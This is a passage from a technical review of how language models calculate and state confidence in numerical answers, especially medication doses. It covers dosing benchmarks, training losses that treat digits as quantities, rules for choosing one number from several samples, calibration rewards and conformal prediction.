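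However, the models got between 85% and 91% of the exam questions right, so a model that always gave 90% confidence would also have looked well calibrated. At GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy on DoseBench, that constant 90% would give an ECE of about 0.35, almost exactly what GPT-5.6-terra scored. So good calibration on the exam doesn't show that a model will be less confident on harder questions about doses.

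Older models' confidence was also a poor guide to which of their exam answers were right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 655 licensing questions, each worded three ways. Average confidence was 76.1% for correct answers and 74.4% for incorrect ones. GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps, at 5.4 points, while Qwen2-7B's confidence was slightly higher for incorrect answers.

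### When no listed answer is right

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, replaced the correct option in 500 MedMCQA questions with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 had been well calibrated on the original questions, with an ECE of 0.040, but it chose the new option only 19.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

| Model | Confidence, original questions | Confidence, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with high confidence |
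|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 69.1% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.3% | 38.2% | 42.8% |

GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o but lowered its confidence more, so it made fewer than half as many high-confidence errors. Counting only abstentions would rank GPT-4o higher.

The test imperfectly simulates missing clinical information, since it included all the patient's details. A model that identified the right drug, which wasn't in the list, might reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false and pick the closest alternative. DoseBench's ambiguous questions are more realistic. In one, a user has taken 500 mg of paracetamol, found it too weak and wants another 500 mg, but doesn't say when they took the first dose.

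Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tested the original questions with added warnings that some details might be missing, and they criticise the models for staying just as confident. But the questions themselves were unchanged, and the models' accuracy barely moved. GPT-5 got 82.8% right without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest one, so there was no reason for it to be less confident.

### Checklists and drug facts

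Kousar and colleagues tried adding a checklist and a fixed sheet of drug facts to the DoseBench prompt. The checklist covered the drug's strength, the proposed and earlier doses, the time between them, the 24-hour total and any missing information. The sheet contained the label rules and warnings. All eight models answered the questions with each addition alone and with both together. The table shows results for the two newest models.

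| Model and measure | Neither | Checklist | Drug facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, correct | 62.2% | 30.9% | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, false approvals | 22.8% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ambiguous questions recognised | 69.0% | 95.2% | 33.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, correct | 54.8% | 42.6% | 67.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, false approvals | 14.9% | 5.3% | 14.9% | 12.3% |
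| GPT-5.6-terra, ambiguous questions recognised | 78.6% | 95.2% | 66.7% | 76.2% |

The checklist reduced false approvals in all eight models, by a median of 9.2 percentage points, and helped them all recognise ambiguous questions, but four became less accurate overall. GPT-5.4-mini stopped approving prohibited doses, but it did so by calling nearly everything ambiguous, and people will soon stop using a model that does that. Its accuracy fell to 30.9%, below the 32.2% it would have got by always answering "yes". It correctly answered only 31 of the 188 questions that had a definite answer, down from 114 before the checklist.

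The drug facts raised accuracy in all eight models, by a median of 3.7 points, but six became worse at recognising ambiguous questions. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 14 of the 42 without the facts and only one with them. Perhaps a sheet of definite rules makes a model more likely to answer as if one of them fits. False approvals rose in three models, fell in three and stayed the same in two, so the facts alone didn't make the models reliably safer.

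GPT-5.6-terra had the highest accuracy under any prompt, 67.0%, when it was given the drug facts. It still got a third of the questions wrong with the rules in the prompt, which suggests that applying the rules is a bigger problem than recalling them. Some of the remaining errors may again come from the annotators' assumptions about health.

With both additions, seven models approved fewer prohibited doses than with the original prompt, and seven were more accurate. Five recognised fewer ambiguous questions. Using both looks like the best compromise for GPT-5.6-terra, which gained 7.4 points of accuracy and missed only one of the 33 ambiguous questions it had previously recognised. Kousar and colleagues tested only one version of the sheet and one of the checklist, so other wordings might change the trade-off.

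### A program with fixed rules

Kousar and colleagues wrote a conventional program to apply the explicit dosing rules. It searches each question for a drug, a dose and a time, then checks the interval and the 24-hour total. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions (16.5%). Most of the failures occurred because people describe timing in too many ways for fixed search patterns to catch.

Even on those 38 questions, the program was right only 34.2% of the time. Its design explains some of its errors. It doesn't check the size of a single dose, so it has no rule against taking 2,000 mg at once. It also normally calculates the new 24-hour total from the dose on the label instead of the one the user proposes. The result shows how hard it is to extract doses from everyday language with fixed patterns. It is much weaker evidence about how well a program would do if users entered the doses and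 times in a form.

### Calculating doses for children

Models do far better when a question supplies every number and asks only for the calculation. Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nine such questions to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards and to three models. In one, a 10 kg child needs 10 mg per kg of the painkiller dipyrone, and the liquid contains 1.25 g per 5 mL. The dose is 100 mg and each mL contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 mL. Misreading 1.25 g as 125 mg would give 4 mL, a tenfold overdose.

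GPT-4o and Claude got all nine questions right (the paper lists the Claude version as both 3.0 and 3.5), Llama 3 8B got six right, and the nurses averaged 93.1%. All three models date from 2024. Nine questions are too few to show that a model is safe, because a model that gets 72% of such questions right in the long run has about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

The nurses and Llama tended to miss different questions. Between 91% and 98% of the nurses correctly answered each of the three questions that Llama got wrong, while Llama correctly answered the two that the nurses missed most often. If that pattern held more widely, comparing a nurse's answer with a model's could reveal many of the errors made by either. But the nurse and the model would have to calculate the dose separately, since a nurse who sees the model's answer first may simply accept it.

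A later test produced much lower scores. For *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (2025), Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues wrote 60 descriptions of children's treatment, half of them containing one error in the dose, frequency or choice of drug. GPT-5 judged 81.7% correctly in English and 75.0% in Arabic. GPT-4o scored 76.7% in English, and Abu-Farha and colleagues warn against generalising from GPT-4o's earlier perfect score.

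In English, GPT-5 missed 3 of the 30 errors and wrongly flagged 8 of the 30 correct treatments. False alarms are less harmful than missed errors, but a pharmacist who gets them on about a quarter of correct prescriptions may start to ignore them. The task also requires more than Levin's, because the model has to recall the right dose to notice an error.

### Turning instructions into a daily dose

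Researchers who study medicines often need to calculate the average daily dose from a prescription's written instructions. For example, a patient might take one 200 mg tablet of hydroxychloroquine, a drug for rheumatic diseases, on five days of the week and two tablets on the other days. That makes nine tablets a week, or 9 × 200 ÷ 7 ≈ 257 mg a day.

*Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task* (Garcia-Agundez, Kay and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this task in November 2023, using 702 instructions for hydroxychloroquine and 22,104 for prednisone, a steroid. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 76.9% of the hydroxychloroquine doses right to within 0.1 mg a day. With 100 examples, it got 94.0% of the hydroxychloroquine doses and about 95% of the prednisone doses right. Both models are now long out of date, so the results are useful mainly for the kinds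 of error they show.

GPT-4's average error on hydroxychloroquine was 4.3 mg a day, against an average dose of 298 mg. Nearly all of that error came from the 6% of answers that were wrong, so those answers must have been off by about 70 mg a day on average, or almost a quarter of the average dose.

Many of the wrong answers came from unclear instructions. Two rheumatologists reviewed 36 cases in which GPT-4 disagreed with the original hydroxychloroquine labels, and each found more than a third of them ambiguous. Some instructions were contradictory because a doctor had added a new dose without deleting the old one. In others, the only direction was to take the drug "as directed". The prompt required the model to reply with only a number, so it could not flag unclear instructions.

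### Reviewing prescriptions

*Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) introduces RxBench, a benchmark for comparing language models with pharmacists at checking prescriptions. It covers 14 kinds of prescription error, one of which is an unsuitable dose, frequency or length of treatment. Eighteen models, the newest from 2025, and 27 hospital pharmacists took a 100-question version.

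| Type of question | Pharmacists, by rank | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| One correct option, share right | 83.3–90.2% | 94.1% (Grok 4) |
| Several correct options, share right | 20.0–23.3% | 80.0% (Qwen3-235B) |
| Short written answer, score out of 1 | 0.245–0.322 | 0.431 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Both groups scored poorly on the written answers, which are closest to real work because prescriptions don't come with a list of possible errors. The marking was strict. An answer that named the wrong kind of error scored zero, and part of the remaining score depended on how closely the proposed correction resembled the reference text, so a pharmacist who gave sound advice in different words could lose marks.

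The pharmacists also had to work without the reference books they would normally have at hand. The questions came from training textbooks, some of which the models may have encountered in training. Yang and colleagues report only overall scores for the comparison, so the results don't show whether models beat pharmacists at spotting wrong doses in particular.

### Doses that the model has to supply

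Most of these studies test whether models can make a decision, calculate from given numbers or judge someone else's dose. DoseBench, the most detailed of them, covers two drugs for adults under US label rules. Fewer studies have the model produce the dose or schedule, where a wrong number would directly cause harm. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of cases in which models gave inaccurate and inconsistent dose recommendations for patients with impaired kidneys.

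*Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares answers from ChatGPT and Gemini with 2025 guidelines on how long before regional anaesthesia patients should stop taking blood thinners. Patients who stop too late still have too much of the drug in their blood, which risks serious complications.

| Answer | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the guideline | 64% | 62% |
| Time too short | 20% | 12% |
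| Time too long | 0% | 22% |
| No specific time | 16% | 4% |

ChatGPT and Gemini were almost equally accurate, but every wrong time that ChatGPT gave was too short, while Gemini's were more often too long. Waiting too long is also risky because it leaves the patient without protection against clots. A tolerance of a day either way would score both kinds of error the same, as would the absolute log error, so a test of doses should report errors in each direction separately, along with the model's confidence in each.

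## Training and decoding methods that treat digits as quantities

Language models learn to write numbers from a training signal that takes no account of how far apart two numbers are. The usual signal is *cross-entropy*, a loss that depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\ln p_{\text{correct}}$$

Suppose the correct digit is 8 and the model gives it a probability of 60%. The cross-entropy loss is 0.51 whether the other 40% is on 9 or on 2.

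Researchers have tried changing the training loss, changing how the final number is picked from the model's samples, and rewarding accurate statements of confidence. These methods can make wrong numbers rarer, bring them closer to the correct values, or bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, but a method that does one of these may not do the others.

### Charging for distance

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, add a penalty called the number token loss (NTL) to cross-entropy. For a correct digit *y*, it is the average distance between *y* and the digits the model might write:

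$$\text{NTL} = \sum_j p_j\,|v_j - y|$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of the digit $v_j$. Putting 40% on 9 gives a penalty of 0.4, and putting 40% on 2 gives 2.4. Another version squares the gap between *y* and the model's average digit, but Zausinger and colleagues point out that this penalty can be zero even when the model's digits are wrong. If the correct digit is 4 and the model splits its probability evenly between 0 and 8, the average is still 4.

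NTL was tested on T5, a small model with 220 million parameters, trained on more than 25 million mathematics problems. On familiar types of problems, NTL raised accuracy from 64% to 75% and cut the average error on a logarithmic scale from 0.13 to 0.10. On harder problems, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.2% and the error fell from 0.785 to 0.744. A variant based on the absolute gap from the average digit reached 42.7% accuracy on the harder problems, but its average error was 0.792, slightly higher than the 0.785 without NTL.

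Later tests of NTL were less favourable. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* compares several losses on arithmetic, using four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. NTL raised accuracy in two models and lowered it in the other two, and in all four the average error was larger than with cross-entropy alone.

Penalizing a model by how far its predicted digits are from the correct one can also make it overconfident. Suppose that in some context the correct digit is 1 in 60% of the training examples and 8 in the rest. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the digits those probabilities, but NTL is lowest when it gives 1 a probability of 100%. If training adds NTL to cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3, Zausinger and colleagues' default, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives 1 a probability of about 69%. With a weight of 2, which the arithmetic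 comparison used, that probability rises to about 88%.

In *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of predictions about households' economic behaviour, fine-tuning with number token loss (NTL) gave better predictions of numbers and probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning. It also reduced total variation, a measure of the gap between two distributions, by 7% to 19% in two models. The benchmark includes GPT-6 Astra only as a reference, so it doesn't show whether NTL would help a model of that size.

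### Smooth MMD

The smooth MMD method, from 2026, compares the model's whole distribution over digits with the correct answer. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the model's probabilities for the digits alone and rescale them to add up to 1.
2. Subtract 1 from the probability of the correct digit and 0 from the others, which leaves a gap $r_i$ for each digit.
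3. Give every pair of digits a similarity, $K_{ij} = \exp\left(-(v_i - v_j)^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)$. With σ at 2, the default, the similarity is 0.88 for 8 and 9 and 0.01 for 8 and 2.
4. Combine the gaps and similarities:

$$\text{SMMD} = \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,r_i r_j + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,(r_i - r_j)^2$$

Training adds three times the sum of two terms to the cross-entropy loss. In the first term, opposite gaps between predicted and target probabilities largely cancel for similar digits, so putting too little probability on 8 and too much on 9 adds little to the loss. The second, "smooth" term increases the loss when similar digits have very different gaps. Its weight α is about 0.12 for ten single digits.

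| Where the other 40% goes | Cross-entropy | NTL | Smooth MMD, first term | Smooth MMD, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 2.4 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

The smoothing term works slightly against the first term here, because the gaps on the neighbouring digits 8 and 9 are −0.4 and +0.4. With both terms, the loss for the distant error is less than three times the loss for the near one, compared with six times under NTL.

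Smooth MMD should not push a model towards overconfidence the way NTL does. Its average value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true shares, so in the example with 1 and 8 the best prediction is still 60% and 40%. If no two digits counted as similar, the first term would be the Brier score, summed over the digits.

The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the set of school word problems:

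| Outcome on 1,319 problems | Cross-entropy | With smooth MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 726 | 762 |
| Off by at most 1, or by at most 1% | 32 | 41 |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 4 |
| Off by any other power of ten | 7 | 6 |
| Off by 50% or more, for another reason | 331 | 283 |
| Other errors | 214 | 223 |
| 90th percentile of the absolute error | 168.40 | 150.00 |

Errors became rarer and somewhat smaller. The error histogram shifted towards small values, and the 90th percentile error fell by 11%. That percentile also falls when more answers are right, because right answers are included as errors of zero. Among wrong answers, the share off by 50% or more for reasons other than a power-of-ten error fell from 56% to 51%.

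Three answers were ten times too small with both losses, and problems whose answers end in 0 or 9 mostly showed no gain. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 61.32% with either loss. On the arithmetic problems, the same model's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.8%, but its average error also rose slightly, from 2.62 to 2.66.

The experiments with smooth MMD didn't measure calibration. In a test on pictures of clocks, models trained with smooth MMD gave the correct digit a higher average probability than models trained with the other losses. Accuracy also rose, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified.

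### How much distance matters

The gains may depend less on numerical distance than the theory suggests. The researchers tested this by using only the first term and scrambling the similarities between digits, so that 8 might count as close to 2 and far from 9.

| Similarities between digits | Accuracy gain, GSM8K | Accuracy gain, clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7 points | 15.6 points |
| Scrambled distances | 1.2 points | 21.6 points |
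| True distances | 2.2 points | 22.2 points |

True distances between digits worked best, but scrambled distances gave more than half of the gain on GSM8K and nearly all of it on the clocks. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving digits extra weight in training, whether or not the distances are correct.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, drop distance altogether. They argue that digits often serve as symbols, in dates and addresses for example, and that models don't represent them in neat numerical order. Their loss charges for probability on any wrong digit, and the charge fades as that probability shrinks. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, it made errors both rarer and smaller:

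| Loss | Correct | Average error, log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.0% | 0.72 |
| NTL | 55.1% | 0.78 |
| DIST², which gives nearby digits partial credit | 54.2% | 0.77 |
| DEL | 57.0% | 0.63 |

Both distance-based losses increased the average error. However, the models solved these problems by writing short programs, so the computer often produced the final digits. The results may reflect how well the models chose the numbers and steps for a program more than how well they wrote an answer digit by digit.

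Zheng and colleagues also measured how widely the models spread probability across digits. Training with NTL made the spread much narrower than training with cross-entropy did, and DIST² made it far wider. They didn't compare the probabilities with accuracy, but two models with such different spreads are unlikely both to be well calibrated.

### Place value and the decimal point

A loss computed digit by digit can fail to reflect the size of an error. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) discusses predictions such as 1.01 and 1.98. If the correct answer is 0.98, then 1.98 has one wrong digit and is off by 1.00, while 1.01 has three wrong digits but is off by only 0.03.

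The paper's own loss gives earlier digits more weight and adds penalties for the relative error and the log error of the whole number. In the smooth MMD comparison, each digit had only 1.2 times the weight of the next, although its place value is ten times as large. Rebuilding the whole number also made each training step take almost three times as long. DEL's default weights are 5 for the hundreds, 3 for the tens, 1 for the ones and 0.98 for the tenths, so for a volume in millilitres, an error in the tenths digit counts almost as much as an error in the ones digit.

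The decimal point is a bigger problem for these losses. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) explains that NTL applies only to numerical tokens, and smooth MMD has the same restriction. If the correct dose is 12.5 mL and the model writes 125, it has put a digit where the decimal point belongs. Only cross-entropy penalises that mistake, and it penalises a tenfold overdose no more than any other wrong token.

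### Choosing one number from many samples

Some methods leave the model unchanged and adjust how a program picks a number from the model's samples. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that the best choice depends on how error is measured. The mode (the most frequent value) is best if only exact answers count, the median for absolute error, and the mean for squared error.

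Suppose a model answers the syrup question four times and gives 11, 11, 12 and 112 mL. The correct dose is 11.25 mL.

| Rule | Number chosen | Error | Average gap from the samples | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 11 mL | 2.2% | 25.5 | 2,551 |
| Median | 11.5 mL | 2.2% | 25.5 | 2,525 |
| Mean | 36.5 mL | 224% | 37.8 | 1,900 |

The mean has the lowest squared gap because it moves towards the one extreme sample, whose gap makes up most of the total once squared. But the samples have two peaks, near 11 and at 112, and the mean falls between them. It is more than three times the correct dose, and none of the model's samples are close to it. Averaging on a logarithmic scale reduces the error but still gives 20 mL.

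The mode and the median can also fail. If the samples are 10.9, 11.1, 11.2, 11.3, 112 and 112, the mode is 112, because the slip produces the same number each time while the good answers differ slightly. The median is 11.25. But if half the samples are 11 and half are 112, the usual median is 61.5, the same as the mean and far from the good answers.

Researchers who combine numerical answers from several models often use the median for this reason, as *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) does for forecasts. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, uses the median to combine scores from three judges. If the judges give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 2/3, a score that no judge gave.

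A program can also check for two peaks before it picks a value. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures how much probability must be added to fill the valleys between peaks, as a share of the new total. Zero means a single peak, and values near 1 mean widely separated peaks. For the four syrup samples, counted in whole millilitres, the result is 0.96. A value that high is a reason to recheck the dose, and reporting only the median would hide it.

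Lukasik and colleagues tested these rules by drawing 16 samples from PaLM-2 models, which are now old, and found that the rules reduced errors slightly. For product ratings from 1 to 5 stars, the median cut the average error from 0.495 to 0.474 in the smallest model but only from 0.294 to 0.291 in the largest. A tenfold error was impossible on that scale. Choosing a different summary doesn't change the model's probabilities, so it can't improve their calibration. It may also make exact answers rarer, since the summary can be a number that wasn't among the samples, as 11.5 was.

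*TRACT* (2025) notes that the mean can still give large errors if the model learned from cross-entropy alone, and describes a loss that trains the mean directly:

$$\text{loss} = \Bigl(y - \sum_{v} p(v)\,v\Bigr)^2$$

This has the same flaw as the squared version of NTL. A model that puts half its probability on 0 mL and half on 22.5 mL has the correct mean, 11.25 mL, but will never write a safe dose.

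### Rewarding honest confidence

All these rules depend on samples that reflect the model's uncertainty. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can remove that uncertainty from the samples. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) warns that rewarding only correctness can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single answer.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a reward for calibration. The model gives an answer and a confidence *c*, and with *z* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

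$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

The second part is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, and stating 90% gives 0.27.

One might worry that a model could do well by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. That would earn exactly 0, while an honest answer with probability *p* of being right earns

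$$p - p(1 - p) = p^2$$

which is never less than 0 and is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper score has this advantage. With a logarithmic score instead, an honest answer with a 50% chance would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer would pay better.

Wang and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen3-8B, training it on mathematics problems:

| Training | Maths: correct | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | General: correct | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
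|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 34.4% | 71.9% | 45.4% | 46.9% | 65.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 64.2% | 31.5% | 73.2% | 43.9% | 51.5% | 64.2% |
| Brier reward added | 65.3% | 14.5% | 82.4% | 44.0% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning first, then Brier reward | 67.2% | 8.6% | 86.3% | 45.7% | 18.2% | 71.3% |

The Brier reward improved calibration on both kinds of question, and accuracy rose only on mathematics. The model still used a few high confidence values for almost all its answers. Before training, fewer than 5% of its answers had a confidence below 50%, and reinforcement learning can't reward values that the model rarely produces.

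The fine-tuning stage in the last row addresses this. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own mark, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 40% of the answers to a question were right, the target was 70% for the right ones and 20% for the wrong ones, so the average target was still 40%. They then balanced the examples so that every target value appeared equally often.

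Many of the mathematics answers are numbers, so these results are relevant to calculated quantities. But the paper marks answers only as right or wrong, so the results don't show whether errors became smaller. The general questions mix numbers with names and other facts, and the paper doesn't report results for numerical answers separately.

### Confidence in a numerical forecast

*Decoding-based Regression* listed the effect of reward-based training on numerical prediction as an open question in 2025. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *GPU Forecasters*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, how much faster a graphics-chip program would run than a reference version. The model gave a probability for each of eight speedup ranges, and the researchers then trained it with different rewards.

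One training reward added the Brier score, which treats all wrong ranges alike. Another added the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which accounts for how far a wrong range is from the right one. If the model puts all its probability on a range next to the right one, the CRPS penalty is 1/7, and if that range is three away, the penalty is 3/7. The Brier penalty is 1 in both cases.

| Reward | ECE | Average error, in multiples of the reference speed |
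|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Correct range only | 0.410 | 0.761 |
| Correct range and CRPS | 0.416 | 0.743 |
| Correct range and Brier score | 0.335 | 0.773 |

Every reward improved calibration but increased the average error. The Brier score gave the best calibration and the largest errors. The decoding rule may explain part of this trade-off, because Khan and colleagues computed the error from only the most likely range. The median of the same distribution might have been closer to the true value.

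CRPS had less effect on calibration than the Brier score, even though CRPS accounts for distance. This comparison somewhat favours the Brier score, since ECE counts a forecast as wrong even if it is only one range off.

Khan and colleagues also checked whether errors were smaller when the model was more confident. For a dose, the size of the error matters more than whether the answer is exactly right. After training with the Brier score, the average error fell almost steadily as stated confidence rose. After training on correctness alone, the link between confidence and error was weaker than in the original model, and some confident forecasts were far off. The test covered one model and 480 programs for six tasks, so the pattern may not hold for recalled facts or doses.

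*From Critic to Confidence* (2026) trains a model with a reward that is highest for an exact answer and falls as the absolute error grows. During training, a second component, the critic, learns to predict this reward, and its prediction serves as the confidence score. The score therefore accounts for the size of the error without requiring a tolerance, but it is no longer a probability of being right. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, a score of 0.7 could mean that a dose is certain to be slightly off, or that it has a 70% chance of being exact and a 30% chance of being ten times too large.

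## Correcting confidence after the model has answered

Anyone who has a set of questions with known answers can correct a model's confidence without retraining the model. For ranges, the main method is *conformal prediction*, which widens every range by an amount learned from past misses.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Epstein and colleagues used the standard version on FermiEval, their set of order-of-magnitude questions. It has four steps:

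1. Collect *n* questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and ask the model for a range on each.
2. Measure how far each true value lies outside its range. For a range from *L* to *U* and a true value *y*, the miss is $s = \max(L - y,\ y - U)$. It is negative if the true value lies inside the range.
3. Sort the misses from smallest to largest and take the one at position $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this miss *q*.
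4. For every new question, lower the bottom of the range by *q* and raise the top by *q*.

Suppose a model gives the following ranges for ten questions, all in powers of ten.

| Position | Range | True value | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 to 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 to 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 to 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 to 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 |
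| 9 | 3 to 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 to 9 | 12 | 3 |

Only six of the ten ranges contain the true value. For 90% coverage, *k* is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so *q* is the largest miss, 3. A new range of 10⁴ to 10⁵ then becomes 10¹ to 10⁸. For 80% coverage, *k* is 9 and *q* is 2. For 95% coverage, *k* is 11. There are only ten misses, so ten questions are too few for a 95% guarantee.

The formula uses *n* + 1 because the new question has a miss too. If the new question is the same kind as the other ten, its miss is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven. It has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest, so widening by the largest old miss gives coverage of at least 10/11, or about 91%. By the same reasoning, a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 questions and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

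This argument holds regardless of how the model produced its ranges. Poor ranges get the same guarantee as good ones, but they have to be widened more.

### Results on FermiEval

Before the correction, intervals at the 99% level covered the true value only about 65% of the time. The correction brought coverage close to the nominal level for all three commercial models and improved the interval score at every level. The table shows the average over the three models.

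| Nominal level | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25.2% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 27.8% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 54%, which matches GPT-4o-mini's result alone at the 99% level (from 237.6 to 109.0).

The corrected ranges are much less informative. GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges had missed 36% of the answers, with a penalty of 200 points for each power of ten by which a range missed. Widening every range by one power of ten at each end could therefore reduce the average penalty by at most 72 points, and would add 2 points for width. The score fell by 129 points, so the correction must have added at least two powers of ten at each end. A range from 1,000 to 10,000 would become 10 to 1,000,000 or wider.

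The size of the correction depends on a few questions. With 500 calibration questions, the fifth-largest miss sets the width of every 99% range, and the largest sets that of every 99.8% range. A handful of wrong reference answers, like the one for the pennies covering Pennsylvania, could make all the ranges far wider than necessary.

The standard method also widens every range equally, including those for quantities the model knows well. Hobor and colleagues avoided this by measuring each miss relative to the width of the model's own range. For an estimate $\hat{y}$ and a range from *l* to *u*, the relative miss and the corrected range are

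$$s = \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{u - l}, \qquad \hat{y} \pm q\,(u - l)$$

If *q* is 3, an estimate of 18% with a range of 16% to 20% becomes 6% to 30%, while one with a range of 17.5% to 18.5% becomes 15% to 21%. This method brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. It relies on the model giving wider ranges where it knows less. It fails if a model gives a range of zero width, which FermiEval allows, because any multiple of zero is zero.

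### Where the guarantee ends

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average, not for each kind of question. Suppose a hospital tests its corrected 90% ranges on 1,000 dose questions, 900 about adults and 100 about newborns. If the ranges contain the right dose for 855 of the adult questions and 45 of the newborn ones, overall coverage is 90%, but coverage for newborns is only 45%. Coverage could also be low for a single drug while overall coverage stays at 90%.

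*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem in a test of detecting language models' false statements. The standard method stayed near its target on average, but its results varied more than those of a version adapted to differences between groups.

A separate correction for each group solves the problem if every group has enough questions. Hobor and colleagues had at most 30 calibration questions for each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset. With 30 questions, the largest miss alone determines a 95% correction. They recommend at least 15 questions per group, but by the formula above, 15 are too few for a 95% guarantee.

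The guarantee also fails when new questions differ from the calibration set. Lin, Li and colleagues tested this in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), using multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. Here the method produces a set of options instead of a range, and the target was for 90% of sets to include the right option. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. All 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half.

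One remedy gives more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones. It needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. It raised median coverage for every model and made the prediction sets modestly larger. However, similar questions can produce very different errors. For example, a question about paracetamol drops resembles one about paracetamol syrup, but the drops may be five times as strong.

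Changing the model can also break the guarantee, because a new version may miss by different amounts. Its users would then have to repeat the calibration.

### Ranges from token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues also built ranges from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. They had the model answer with a single whole number, the power of ten, and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They selected numbers from most to least probable until their combined probability passed the requested level, and took the range from the smallest to the largest number selected.

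For example, a model might put 60% on an exponent of 3, 25% on 4, 8% on 2 and 4% on 9. The first three add up to 93%, so the 90% range is 10² to 10⁴. The 95% range must also include 9, so it runs from 10² to 10⁹, even though the model assigns very little probability to exponents 5 to 8.

| Nominal level | Coverage, stated range | Coverage, token range | Score, stated range | Score, token range | Score, conformal range |
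|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The token ranges contained the answer far more often than GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges did, but their interval score was worse at the 90% level. The added width or the size of the remaining misses must have outweighed the gain in coverage. The conformal ranges scored better at all three levels.

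Token ranges don't require a calibration set unless the evaluator also wants to adjust the temperature. They require access to token probabilities, and the interfaces for the Claude and Grok models didn't provide enough of them. Reading only the first token is another weakness, because a negative power such as −3 probably begins with a separate token for the minus sign, which doesn't show the size of the number.

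### Agreement between attempts

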